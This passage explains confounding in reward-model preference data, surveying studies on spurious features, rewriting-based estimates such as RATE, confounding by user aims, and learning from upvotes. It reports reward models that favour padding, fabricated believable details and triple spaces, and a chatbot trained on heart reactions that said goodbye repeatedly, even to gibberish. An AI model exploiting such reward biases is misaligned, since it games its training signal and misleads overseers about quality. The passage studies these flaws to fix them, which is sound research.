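The experiment is much weaker evidence about why the annotators chose as they did. They may have disliked being refused, wanted the explicit content, or found the refusals preachy. Flipping a label reverses the reward for everything that distinguishes the two responses, so it would work equally well in each of these cases, and it would also work if a hidden common cause were responsible. The researchers flipped labels where they judged the users' preferences to be unsafe, so the resulting improvement is a correction of values and not evidence that those preferences were confounded.

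### Why the same feature can change sign

Movva and colleagues also compared the same features across datasets, using a language model to mark them in 10,000 random pairs from each. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it on HH-RLHF. LMArena users preferred an informal tone, the feature PRISM's annotators disliked most. Reddit users preferred a critical stance, but Community Alignment's annotators did not.

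Different people sometimes want different things. Community Alignment records who made each choice, and the researchers estimate that 18% of its annotators prefer paragraphs to lists, though most strongly prefer lists. A dataset that happened to recruit from this minority would show the opposite sign for lists.

Preferences can depend just as much on the prompt. A joke that suits a light-hearted Reddit thread may be unwelcome in a conversation about abortion. Within HH-RLHF, annotators generally disliked responses that deflected, but preferred a refusal when the request was violent or illegal. Instructions to annotators may explain other differences, but not those between PRISM and Community Alignment, where people received the same instruction to start conversations guided by their values.

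The source of the responses can reverse the sign of a feature's apparent effect on approval, even if the readers, prompts and instructions are identical. Suppose readers care only about expertise. If weaker language models write most of the informal answers, informality will correlate with low expertise and appear to lower approval. It will appear to raise approval if people write the responses and those who know a subject well tend to write casually. In the formula above, δ changes sign between the two cases while β_j stays at zero.

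If a feature's coefficient reverses between datasets, it is not a fixed effect of the feature, but the reversal doesn't show what changed. Agreement between datasets doesn't prove causation either, because the same confounder may be present in all of them. Formal tests that compare data collected under different conditions need assumptions about what stayed the same, and these seven datasets differ in almost everything.

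### Searching the data or the model

Three other tools search for features that nobody specified in advance. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) looks for superficial patterns that predict labels. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain why a reward model scored one response above another. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) searches for features that a reward model favours but a capable AI judge disfavours.

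| Work | What it studies | Does it intervene? |
|---|---|---|
| Movva and colleagues | Seven preference datasets | Only on labels, in the flipping experiment |
| Ravuru and Srivastava | The data in RewardBench 2 | Not on this data, though they edit texts to test other models |
| He and colleagues | Three reward models | Yes, by adding and removing features |
| Wang and colleagues | One reward model, Skywork-V2-8B | Yes, by rewriting responses |

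In UNMASK, a language model proposes patterns as short pieces of code that return true or false for any text. UNMASK keeps those that predict a label in one part of the data and again in another. On RewardBench 2's safety questions, every response that matched the pattern for an apologetic refusal had the same label. This correlation need not be spurious, since refusing is often the correct response to an unsafe request. On the questions that test whether an answer stays focused, long or heavily formatted responses were more often rejected. Ravuru and Srivastava present these findings as known biases of reward models, but they tested no reward model on this data. A reward model trained on the focus questions would penalise length, the reverse of the familiar bias towards long responses.

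Their experiments on ordinary text classifiers show that a model does not always use a correlation in its training data. They tested two classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, on ten patterns that predicted labels in a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. Editing out the patterns shifted BERT's predictions for nine of them and RoBERTa's for only six. Removing one of the patterns most strongly associated with the labels shifted neither classifier's predictions, although only 27 edited examples were available to test it.

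He and colleagues test each proposed explanation by adding the feature to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower it. Even after they trained their explainer on the results of such tests, its proposals passed both only 38% to 48% of the time, depending on the models involved. Plausible explanations of a reward model are evidently often wrong. The researchers also used 50 response pairs to identify six suspected biases in one reward model, including padding, polished language and more assertive wording.

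They then trained the reward models on examples in which the rejected response had these features. One model's score on a benchmark that tests for such weaknesses rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain did not depend on finding the biases.

Wang and colleagues give two definitions of a reward model's bias towards a feature. The first compares the average scores of responses that have the feature with those of responses that don't. The second compares versions of the same response with and without it. Only the second comparison intervenes on the feature, which removes confounding by the rest of the response. They chose it mainly because rare features hardly ever appear in sampled responses. They concede that their rewrites may still change other things.

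The search produced 17 candidate biases, and 10 passed the final tests on new prompts. In a related check, adding false but believable details to answers about invented events raised the score by 2.52 points on average. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that lead corresponds to a 93% chance of winning, but the AI judge preferred the altered answers only 16% of the time. The effect of a feature also depended on the prompt. Turning text into a list barely changed scores across a broad mixture of prompts but added 2.30 points for how-to questions. The reward model was the same in both cases, so a change of annotators cannot explain the difference.

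Putting three spaces between words also raised scores on questions about politics. None of the responses that Wang and colleagues sampled had triple spaces before this edit. If triple spaces were just as rare in the reward model's training data, neither annotators' tastes nor a hidden common cause can easily explain the bias, and it may be an accident of how the network scores text unlike anything in its training.

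## Rewriting responses to measure what a reward model rewards

A reward model can score any text, so a researcher can test whether it rewards length by lengthening a response and scoring it again, much as Wang and colleagues did with triple spaces. This works even if the reward model was trained on confounded data. A hidden common cause can affect the prompts, responses and choices in a preference dataset, but the trained reward model is a fixed function, and the researcher chooses its input.

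The hard part is changing the length and nothing else. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, use a language model to rewrite responses, and they propose a way to cancel out the other changes it makes. (RATE stands for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators.)

### Rewriting twice

Comparing the average scores of a dataset's long and short responses, which Reber and colleagues call the naive estimate, is simpler than rewriting responses but can show an effect of length where there is none. In the toy dataset, a reward model that scored only correctness would give long responses higher scores on average, even though padding a response would not raise its score. This confounding is in the data used for the test, so it can mislead a researcher even if the reward model's training data had none.

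Let Y(1) and Y(0) be a long and a short version of the same response to prompt X, identical in every other way. The quantity of interest is the average treatment effect:

ATE = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))]

A dataset contains only one of the two versions, so Reber and colleagues have GPT-4o write the other, with instructions to change only the length. But GPT-4o also corrects typos, removes stray HTML tags and makes casual writing more formal, all of which can affect the score.

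Their solution is to have GPT-4o rewrite its own rewrite back to the original length, and then to compare the two rewrites. Write Re(y, w) for a rewrite of response y that makes it long (w = 1) or short (w = 0). If the original is short, the estimated effect of length is

R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

and if the original is long, it is

R(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(x, Re(y, 0))

The RATE estimate is the average over all responses. Both versions now have GPT-4o's polish, so the subtraction should remove it. In this example with invented scores, length adds 0.3 points and polish adds 1 point:

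| | Short original | Long original |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the original | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| Score of the rewrite | 6.3 (long) | 6.0 (short) |
| Score of the rewrite of the rewrite | 6.0 (short) | 6.3 (long) |
| Effect of length from one rewrite | 6.3 − 5.0 = 1.3 | 5.3 − 6.0 = −0.7 |
| Effect of length from two rewrites | 6.3 − 6.0 = 0.3 | 6.3 − 6.0 = 0.3 |

With equal numbers of short and long originals, the errors from single rewrites would cancel on average only if polish helped both kinds equally.

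Reber and colleagues tested whether starting with a vowel affects the score of a film review, using data in which the reviews that started with a vowel had typos. One review began "Imagine that you aer asked by yoru date" and scored 0.064. When GPT-4o changed the first word to "Picture", it also corrected the typos, and the score rose to 0.096. Changing the first word back to "Imagine" lowered the score only to 0.095. The estimated reduction from starting with a vowel is therefore 0.032 points with the single rewrite and 0.001 with the double rewrite.

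RATE is unbiased under two assumptions. Reber and colleagues divide a response's features into the target feature W, features Z that rewriting leaves alone, such as the topic, and features ξ that it may change, such as the wording. They first assume that the score is a sum of two parts:

R = R₁(x, W, Z) + R₂(x, ξ)

They also assume that every rewrite draws ξ from the same distribution, whichever way it changes W. R₂ then has the same average in both rewrites and cancels from the difference, leaving R₁(x, 1, Z) − R₁(x, 0, Z).

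The second assumption is doubtful when the attribute is length. One response in the paper includes the question "When was the last time you compared an Orc IRL to WoW?" Lengthening the response changes the wording to "the last occasion on which you drew a comparison", and shortening that version makes it plain again. If lengthening tends to make prose stuffier, RATE measures the combined effect of length and stuffiness.

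Other studies handle the rewriter's habits differently. Wang et al. also compare two rewrites, and they use rewriters from three companies so that one model's quirks are less likely to explain a result. He et al. compare a single rewrite with the original. Any polish the rewriter adds should then help an explanation pass when the rewrite adds a feature, which is expected to raise the score, and hinder it when the rewrite removes one, which is expected to lower the score. Explanations did pass more often when features were added than when they were removed in eight of the nine combinations of reward model and fully trained explainer, though there could be other reasons for that.

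### Tests of the method

To check RATE against a known answer, Reber and colleagues used a sentiment classifier as the reward model, scoring each film review by how positive the classifier estimated it to be. The classifier is very accurate, so they assume that length has almost no effect on the score. They then built a series of samples, each with about 9,000 reviews, in which length and sentiment were increasingly correlated. In the first sample, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long. In the last, every positive review was long and every negative one was short.

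The naive estimate of length's effect became large as the correlation grew, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero. The last sample has no overlap, so no adjustment of the original scores could separate length from sentiment. Rewriting separates them by creating the long negative reviews the sample lacks.

A similar test used 5,148 responses from HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings of several qualities. Reber and colleagues measured how helpfulness affects the scores of a reward model called ArmoRM, using samples in which helpfulness was increasingly correlated with complexity. The true effect is unknown, but it shouldn't depend on how the researchers choose the sample. The naive estimate rose with the correlation, while RATE's stayed nearly constant. Estimates from single rewrites were only slightly less stable than RATE's, perhaps because half the responses in each sample were helpful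 and half were not, so errors from the two halves could partly cancel.

The researchers also applied RATE to three real reward models, and its estimates often differed substantially from the naive ones. The naive estimate overstated how much one model, FsfairX, rewards length. NCSOFT had built a second model, OffsetBias, to correct several biases in FsfairX, including its length bias. According to RATE, OffsetBias removed the length bias but also began to penalise complexity. The third model, ArmoRM, had little length bias and did not penalise complexity.

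Reber and colleagues chart these effects and also print ArmoRM's scores for eight randomly chosen answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Across those eight, the average effect of length is 0.019 points with single rewrites and 0.002 with double rewrites, on scores that run from about 0.08 to 0.17. Eight answers are far too few to settle how much ArmoRM rewards length, but they suggest that most of the apparent effect in single rewrites can come from polish. The second rewrite is also cheap, since rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

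### Features that resist rewriting

A rewriter cannot make a wrong answer correct without changing anything else, because correctness depends on what the answer says. If it replaces only the final number in a wrong solution, the number no longer follows from the working, and fixing the working too changes much of the text. A short factual answer comes closest to an exception, since changing a date can make it wrong without affecting its style.

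Rewriting for helpfulness has a similar problem. GPT-4o turned a useful summary of treatments for anxiety into "There are pills and talking." It was then told to make that sentence helpful, but it no longer had the original information and Reber and colleagues had not shown it the prompt, so its second rewrite asked for more details about the pills. The original and the two rewrites scored 0.164, 0.047 and 0.040, respectively. From this example, RATE would estimate that helpfulness slightly lowers the score.

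Even sentiment can be hard to isolate. In one response, a rewrite changed a list of what a criminal justice degree can provide into a list of what it can't, and the score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. The rewrite was more negative but also false. A second rewrite can't correct for this because it cancels only the changes that both rewrites share, and here the truth of the text changes along with its sentiment.

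Reber and colleagues recommend reading samples of the rewrites and revising the instructions. Relying on an AI judge to check the rewrites is risky. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) tested four AI judges on passages with a small change of meaning, such as "often" becoming "always". The judges wrongly approved the change 23 to 60 percentage points more often when it was part of a broader rewrite than when it stood alone. A checklist reduced these errors considerably. However, *VoirDire* (2026), which uses rewrites to find biases that AI judges share, proves that imperfect rewrites do limited damage if their unintended effects are small compared with the intended one.

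### Measuring a dependence and explaining it

Even a perfect rewrite shows only how much the score depends on a feature, not why the model learned that dependence. Longer responses might impress annotators or include steps that readers need, or length and approval might share a cause. If annotators chose the longer response equally often in all three cases, a reward model whose only input was length would learn the same dependence each time, and RATE would give the same estimate.

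The dependence may come from the base model's pretraining rather than the preference data. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared reward models built on Llama and Gemma language models. The Llama-based ones gave relatively high scores to words about achievement and freedom, and the Gemma-based ones to words about love and relationships. The difference persisted when the researchers trained both kinds on identical preference data, so differences between annotators can't be the cause.

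To separate these origins, researchers need experiments on people as well as on the model. They could show annotators the same pairs of rewrites that they gave the reward model. They could also measure the quality of both versions without relying on approval, for example by checking facts, as Hosking and colleagues did in their study of assertiveness. Finally, they could use rewriting to set the feature at random in a new preference dataset, collect fresh choices and train the reward model again. Randomising the feature breaks its link with any hidden common cause. If only one origin is at work and the rewrites are clean, the results should be:

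| Origin of the dependence | Do annotators' choices change with the feature? | Does quality change? | Does the dependence survive retraining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden common cause | No | No | No |
| Annotators' taste | Yes | No | Yes |
| Real contribution to quality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pretrained language model | No | No | Possibly |

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, carried out the first of these experiments. They used RATE's double rewriting to strengthen five features and scored the resulting pairs with four reward models. For each feature, they also collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs. The results for three of the features were:

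| Feature strengthened | Reward models preferred that version | People preferred that version |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Lists and structure | 89.5% | About as often |

People liked structure as much as the reward models did, so the models' preference for it can be explained without a hidden common cause. The models' preference for length is harder to attribute to annotators' taste, because people usually chose the shorter version. But the rewrites changed the wording as well as the length. In the paper's example, a plain sentence about exercise grew to include "muscular fortification through resistance training", and people may have disliked the pompous phrasing rather than the length.

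The reward models showed almost no preference for or against jargon, while people strongly disliked it. Yet in a sample of the models' training data, when only one of two responses contained jargon, annotators chose that response 54.4% of the time. Perhaps expertise was a hidden common cause of both jargon and better content, and the better content hid people's dislike of the jargon. This evidence is only suggestive, because different people judged the rewrites and the training data, and their tastes may have differed. The jargon in the rewrites could also be extreme ("hemodynamic homeostasis"), so it may not resemble the jargon in ordinary responses.

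### Using sensitivity during training

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits responses while the reward model is still training. It uses simple rules to alter the surface of the chosen response, for example by removing headings, cutting repetition or replacing confident phrases with neutral ones, and leaves the rejected response unchanged. Edits to maths and code must preserve every number.

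Let m be the chosen response's lead over the rejected one before an edit, and m′ its lead afterwards. The pair's sensitivity is

s = average of |m − m′| + μ × (share of edits after which the rejected response wins)

where μ sets the penalty for such reversals. The pair then gets a weight of max(0.1, 1 − s) in the usual loss. If the edits shift the lead by half a point on average and cause no reversals, the pair counts half as much as normal.

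Liu and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3 model on human preferences, with and without this weighting, and tested them on three benchmarks:

| Accuracy (%) | Qwen3-4B, ordinary | Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | Qwen3-8B, ordinary | Qwen3-8B, DynaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, overall | 69.0 | 73.1 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| RM-Bench, hard questions | 41.3 | 50.0 | 49.8 | 54.4 |
| RewardBench | 83.2 | 85.5 | 86.9 | 87.5 |
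| RewardBench 2 | 63.5 | 66.1 | 67.9 | 68.0 |

The largest gains were on RM-Bench's hard questions, where superficial features are a poor guide to quality. Even so, the smaller model reached only 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing between two responses. The larger model gained almost nothing on RewardBench 2.

The weights need to be updated as the model learns. When Liu and colleagues calculated them only once, before training, the smaller model's overall accuracy on RM-Bench fell to 66.4%, lower than with ordinary training. Updating them throughout training added 12% to 13% to the computation. Training on the edited responses as extra examples worked slightly less well than using them only to set the weights.

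DynaCF reduces a pair's weight based on the size of a dependence, without establishing what caused it. This is the intended result if headings merely shared a cause with approval. But DynaCF will also discount a good label if an annotator chose a response because its headings made a long answer easier to follow.

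## When users' aims shape both their prompts and their ratings

In much preference data, the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, so their expertise or purpose can influence both. Editing a response does not change that person's expertise or purpose. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar believe they are the first to address this kind of confounding in preference learning.

### Experts and jargon

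The medical experts in their example ask niche questions and like jargon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a chatbot's users are experts. When users are offered a technical answer and a plain one, experts choose the technical answer 80% of the time and laypeople choose it 30% of the time, whatever the topic.

| | Niche questions | Everyday questions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions that experts write | 90% | 10% |
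| Technical answer wins in the dataset | 75% | 35% |
| Technical answer would win if users got questions at random | 55% | 55% |

The topic of a question doesn't change which kind of answer a user prefers, but the data make it look as if niche questions need technical answers. A reward model trained on these choices will favour the technical answer to a niche question, so a layperson who asks one will get an answer that only 30% of laypeople prefer.

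How much this matters depends on who uses the finished system. If experts still write 90% of the niche questions, the technical answer is the best guess for an unknown user, and the reward model has learned something useful from the confounded data. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *PRISM-X* that users with different preferences tend to write different prompts, so a model trained on everyone's pooled choices can tailor its answers without any record of who is asking. The error appears when the mix of users changes, for example when patients start asking questions that mostly doctors used to ask.

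Real prompts vary with who writes them, though not overwhelmingly. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) sorted people's opening prompts into 22 topics and tested whether traits such as age, gender and religion predicted the topic. About 11% of the coefficients were significant, compared with the 1% expected by chance. Older people, for instance, asked more about elections and travel. Yet 84% of small clusters of similar prompts had writers at least as varied as a random sample would, and people disagreed about the answers to near-identical prompts. This is encouraging for overlap, but people in a demographically varied cluster could still all have the same aim.

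### From texts to features

Besides unconfoundedness and overlap, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar assume consistency, which means that the recorded choice is the one the annotator would make if assigned that prompt and pair. If users' aims confound the data, unconfoundedness and overlap must hold within each group of users who share an aim c, and then

E[L(x; y, y′) | C = c] = E[L | x, y, y′, C = c]

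The left side is the share of those users who would choose y over y′ if they all faced prompt x and this pair. The right side is the share who chose y among those who actually faced that prompt and pair.

Taken literally, overlap requires every possible pair of responses to have some chance of reaching every kind of user. This is unrealistic for text, since usually at most one person judges any given pair. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore replace each text with the features that matter.

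They assume *latent sufficiency*, meaning that the reward depends on the prompt and response only through a list of features, such as topic, correctness and tone. Two answers to the same prompt with identical features must then get the same reward, even if they share hardly any words. *Latent overlap*, also called latent positivity, requires every combination of these features to have some chance of occurring in the prompt and the two responses. When users' aims are a confounder, every combination must be possible among users with each aim. Under these assumptions, an analyst can predict the choice between two new responses from past choices between responses with the same features.

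The list has to include features of the prompt, because they usually change what makes a response good. A summary should be more concise than a short story, for example. Prompt features would cancel out if they only added the same constant to both responses' scores.

There is a tradeoff between latent sufficiency and latent overlap. A longer list of features is more likely to include everything that matters, but it also creates more combinations that must occur in the data. Ten yes-or-no features per response give over a million combinations for a pair. Some combinations, such as those with an answer that is both complete and succinct, will be rare however much data a developer collects. The reward model also isn't given the list, so it has to learn the relevant features from the same limited data.

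### Two good qualities that seldom conflict

To measure the damage from weak overlap, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which responses have scores for qualities such as truthfulness and instruction-following. They defined the true reward as

r = ¼ × truthfulness + ¾ × instruction-following

and labelled whichever response had the higher r as preferred, breaking ties at random. They then drew four training sets of 15,000 pairs. In each set, the difference in truthfulness between the two responses had a chosen correlation with the difference in instruction-following. The reward models received the texts and labels but not the scores.

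One test used new pairs with the same correlation as the training set. The other used only pairs in which the more truthful response was worse at following instructions.

| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Conflicting pairs are probably harder for any model, because the two qualities partly cancel and leave a smaller difference in reward. It is therefore more informative to compare rows within the last column, where accuracy falls by 6.7 points, than to compare columns. On similar pairs accuracy falls by only 1.7 points, so a developer who tested only on those would hardly notice the drop. The natural correlation in UltraFeedback is 0.63, so ordinary training data are close to the third row.

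This is a problem of overlap, and no hidden confounder is involved. A formula produced the labels, so no annotator's aims could affect them, and both qualities really do raise the reward. The trouble is that when one response is better on both, its victory gives no information about how much each quality counts. If the differences follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, the share of pairs that conflict is

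1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π

This is half the pairs at a correlation of 0 but only 14% at 0.9, or about 2,200 of the 15,000.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar regard this as a statistical problem that unlimited data would solve, which is right if the model can read both qualities perfectly from the text. If it can't, each quality remains useful evidence of the other no matter how many pairs there are, just as length was evidence of correctness in the toy example. The experiment can't show how much of the loss more data would recover, because all four training sets were the same size.

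### Breaking the link between aims and prompts

In HH-RLHF, annotators' aims are almost inseparable from their prompts. Annotators who judged helpfulness mostly wrote ordinary requests, while those who judged harmlessness wrote prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar asked how a reward model trained on such data would predict the choices of someone who cares about harmlessness but sees an ordinary request, or who cares about helpfulness but sees a prompt meant to provoke bad behaviour.

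The original dataset has no labels for these mismatched cases, so the labels came from *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), which had used GPT-3.5 to judge pairs by the opposite aim. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar mixed matched and mismatched cases into six training sets of 30,000 examples each. The share of cases in which the aim matched the prompt type ranged across the sets from 50% to 100%, in steps of 10 percentage points. At 50%, the prompt type carries no information about the aim, so there is no confounding.

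They compared three architectures, all of which received the user's aim as an input but not the prompt type:

- The base model adds the aim to a numerical summary of the text and passes both through one network.
- The two-headed model turns the text into a shared representation, then scores it with a separate part, or head, for each aim.
- The adversarial model has the same two heads and also a network that tries to guess the aim from the shared representation. Training rewards the representation for making this guess fail, in the hope that it will discard the prompt type and keep whatever affects the choice.

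Accuracy on mismatched cases fell as the match became closer:

| Aim matches prompt type in training | Base | Two-headed | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

When all the training examples were matched, all three models scored 64% to 68% on matched cases but below 55% on mismatched ones. No architecture can make up for having no mismatched examples, and the adversarial model did worst. When just a tenth of the training examples were mismatched, the adversarial model's accuracy rose by more than five points.

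Some of the improvement doesn't come from correcting for confounding. The two-headed model beat the base model by 2.9 points at 50%, where there was no confounding. The adversarial model's lead over the two-headed model is better evidence that correcting for confounding helps, since it grew from 0.8 points at 50% to 2.7 at 80%.

People supplied the matched labels and GPT-3.5 supplied the mismatched ones, so a training set with fewer mismatches also has fewer labels from GPT-3.5. When GPT-3.5 judged pairs by the same aim as the original annotators, it agreed with them only 63% of the time. Part of the fall in accuracy may therefore come from training the models on fewer of GPT-3.5's judgements.

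The researchers gave every model the user's aim, so the experiment doesn't detect a hidden confounder. It shows that a link between aims and prompts can harm a reward model, and that a developer who has recorded the aims can repair some of the harm. The adversarial method needs that record because its guessing network learns from the true aims.

### Finding out what users want

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that developers usually can't observe users' aims directly. They suggest asking users to briefly explain their choices, or inferring aims from demographics and past conversations. Their gold standard is to assign prompts and responses at random to a representative group of people. This breaks the link between aims and prompts even when the aims are unknown, but annotators then have to judge answers to questions they might never ask.

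Reasons can work well when they are accurate. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, simulated robots that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In the training data for each task, the larger cube was always the same colour, and each preference came with the reason "the cube is larger". Their method splits the model's representation of a robot's movement into a part that lines up with the reason and a remainder. It trains the first part to account for the choice and penalises any difference in reward that comes from the remainder. With the colours swapped, accuracy on one picking task was 82%, compared with 60% for a similar model without reasons, and it was still 78% when only a quarter of the pairs had reasons.

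However, the researchers generated these reasons themselves, and every one named the true cause. People's reasons are vaguer. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed PRISM participants' ratings of why they had chosen a response. The reasons had a standardised association of 0.55 with the qualities participants perceived in the response, such as helpfulness, but only 0.03 with its length. Someone who truthfully reports choosing an answer because it was helpful may not know that its length made it seem helpful.

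Chen and colleagues also tested whether personal information helps predict choices in unseen conversations. A model without personal information ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly. Adding people's reasons from other conversations changed accuracy by −0.17 points, and estimating personal tastes from their other ratings changed it by −0.02, neither of which is a detectable improvement. Concrete written feedback, such as requests for shorter answers, added 0.13 points, while a better model with no personal information added 1.11.

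People differed consistently in how much they rewarded length, but the gains are small partly because participants had a median of only six conversations, far too few to estimate one person's tastes reliably. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues invited 530 PRISM participants back to compare several models without knowing which was which. Participants' first choice was a model tuned to their own earlier ratings in 31.8% of trials, and a model tuned to everyone's earlier ratings in 28.5%.

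These results are discouraging, but they don't quite test the proposal. Both studies measured how well personal information helps predict or satisfy the preferences of people who choose their own prompts, so any link between aims and prompts remained. An inferred aim might help more on data that break this link, as the mismatched cases in HH-RLHF do.

### One ranking for users who disagree

A reward model that gives each answer a single score has to combine the preferences of users who want different things, even if a developer assigns prompts at random. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects choices but is not an input to the reward model. It includes users' aims as well as annotators' moods and careless mistakes. Hidden context is a confounder only if it also affects prompts or responses.

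Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the dataset compares all pairs of answers equally often, a standard reward model ranks them by Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is its chance of winning a comparison, averaged over all answers, with a comparison against itself counted as 50%.

We can apply a set of numbers from their proofs to three answers to one question: a full explanation, a summary and a one-line reply. Suppose 60% of users want to learn the subject, so they prefer the explanation to the summary and the summary to the one-line reply. Another 30% rank the summary first, the one-line reply second and the explanation last. The remaining 10% prefer the one-line reply, then the summary, then the explanation.

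| | Beats explanation | Beats summary | Beats one-line reply | Borda count | Average value to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | (50%) | 60% | 60% | 57% | 6 |
| Summary | 40% | (50%) | 90% | 60% | 2.8 |
| One-line reply | 40% | 10% | (50%) | 33% | 2 |

For the last column, the explanation is worth 10 to the users who want it and 0 to everyone else. The summary is worth 3 to most users and 1 to the last group, and the one-line reply is worth 2 to everyone.

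The explanation has by far the highest average value, and a majority prefers it to each alternative. But the reward model scores the summary highest because the summary so often beats the one-line reply. If the one-line reply were not in the dataset, the explanation would come first. This example has no confounding, since each comparison goes to a random user, and the result would be the same with unlimited data.

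No method can always recover users' average values from comparisons. Suppose half the users value answer B 3 points more than answer A, and the other half value it 1 point less. B is then better by 1 point on average. If the first half instead value B 1 point more and the other half 3 points less, B is worse by 1 point on average. Half the users choose B in both cases, so the comparisons can't distinguish the two cases.

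### What a spread of scores can reveal

To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model to output a distribution of scores for each response. They call this distributional preference learning. In one version, the model gives each response a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that response a beats response b is

Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

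where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A response gets a large σ if people's choices about it are inconsistent in a way that its mean score can't explain. The researchers then calculate

r² = variance of μ / (variance of μ + average σ²)

and interpret 1 − r² as the share of the variation in scores that comes from hidden context.

They tested this on HH-RLHF without telling the model which aim lay behind each label. With one aim at a time, r² was 0.89 for helpfulness and 0.77 for harmlessness. On the combined data, it fell to 0.53. A second version of the method, which spreads each response's score over ten possible values, had an r² of 0.63 for helpfulness, 0.53 for harmlessness and 0.41 on the combined data.

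The fall in r² shows that the method can respond to a missing variable. A single value is much harder to interpret, since the same helpfulness data gave 0.89 in one version and 0.63 in the other, and a developer with a real dataset usually has no unmixed version for comparison. A low r² also doesn't identify the missing variable, and it could reflect careless annotators as easily as conflicting aims.

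Developers can read the responses with the largest spread, σ, to look for its cause. They can also score each response cautiously, using the low end of its distribution. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried cautious scoring on 187 pairs, each with a safe answer and a harmful one that a user had tricked a chatbot into giving. An ordinary reward model trained on both aims preferred the harmful answer in 25.1% of pairs. Cautious scoring with the second version reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

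But the method is likely to miss hidden context when aims strongly influence prompts, which is when confounding is worst. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that reward models trained on the original HH-RLHF labels could predict from the prompt which aim applied. They therefore relabelled half the data by the opposite aim, so that the prompt no longer revealed the aim, before testing whether the method could detect it. If only experts ask niche questions in a dataset, their choices may agree closely. The method would then detect little hidden context for those questions, even if laypeople would have chosen differently.

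## Training on upvotes and other recorded outcomes

Paid annotators judge what a developer sends them. There are far larger records of what people do by choice, such as upvoting, clicking, copying answers and leaving ratings. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) extracted 186,000 usable pieces of feedback from real chatbot conversations and trained a reward model on them. Because this kind of feedback doesn't come from an experiment, it can be biased by what readers choose to read and by which of them respond.

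In *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024) use hateful text to illustrate how readers' choice of what to read affects recorded ratings. People who use hate speech seek out more of it and rate it more favourably, so its recorded ratings are higher than randomly chosen readers would give. The reader's attitude is a common cause of exposure and approval, much as users' aims shape both their prompts and their ratings.

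Selective responding can lead a chatbot to say goodbye more often. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether users of Meta's chatbot would react to a message with a heart. Users give hearts to about 0.1% of messages, often to end a conversation on a friendly note, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The researchers then trained the chatbot on this reward together with rewards for helpfulness and safety. The share of its responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and it sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to users typing gibberish.

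The end of a pleasant conversation is a plausible common cause of both the goodbye and the heart. It was only partly hidden, because the reward model received up to ten earlier turns. Han and colleagues also assigned users at random to the old or new chatbot, and the new one received 28% more hearts, so the new chatbot as a whole does cause more hearts. But it was also more cheerful, so the experiment can't show whether the goodbyes contributed to the increase.

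### Subtracting the effect of a known cause

*Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (Loghmani, 2025) studies confounders that are recorded in the data. On Academia Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site about university life, answers posted on Mondays had higher scores than those posted on Fridays. Questions showed the same pattern, and their scores rose and fell with views, so heavier traffic on Mondays is a more likely explanation than better writing.

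Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every Monday answer to see whether a language model would pick up the pattern. A model trained to imitate the answers used "Happy" in 13.7% of its outputs, about the one in seven expected. After further training with DPO on pairs ranked by score, it used the word in 21.2% of them.

The imbalance behind this increase was tiny. In pairs with exactly one Monday answer, that answer won 958 times and lost 887 times, a gap that could easily be chance. Under the Bradley–Terry formula it is worth ln(958/887) = 0.077 points of reward. The policy that maximises reward minus the penalty multiplies the odds of a feature by e^(reward/τ), and Loghmani set τ to 0.1:

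e^(0.077/0.1) ≈ 2.2

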